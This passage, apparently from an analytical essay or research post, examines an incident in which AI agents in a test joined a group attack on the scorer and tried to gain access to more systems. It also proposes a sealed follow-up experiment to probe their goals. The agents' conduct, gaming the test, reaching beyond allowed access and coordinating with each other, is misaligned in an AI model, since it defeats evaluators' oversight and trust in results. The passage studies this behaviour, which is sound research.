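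Finally, the agents responded to new information in ways that served their aim. Participation in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent showed that it could work. When a volunteer seemed to have permanently ended its own run, other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. These changes show that the agents' tactics depended on circumstances. But directive correlation requires a suitable response across a range of circumstances, and the agents' main circumstance never changed, because they believed throughout the incident that the scorer would reject the flags they had.

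An experimenter could change this by telling the agents, in a sealed copy of the test, that the scorer checks only the flag. If each agent only wanted to pass, those with flags should submit them and stop. If they stayed on the board and kept trying to gain access to more systems, passing the test could not be their only goal. Repeating the test without the board would show whether that behaviour depended on the group. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model that drove the incident, so for now the experimenter would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol or another model, which might behave differently.
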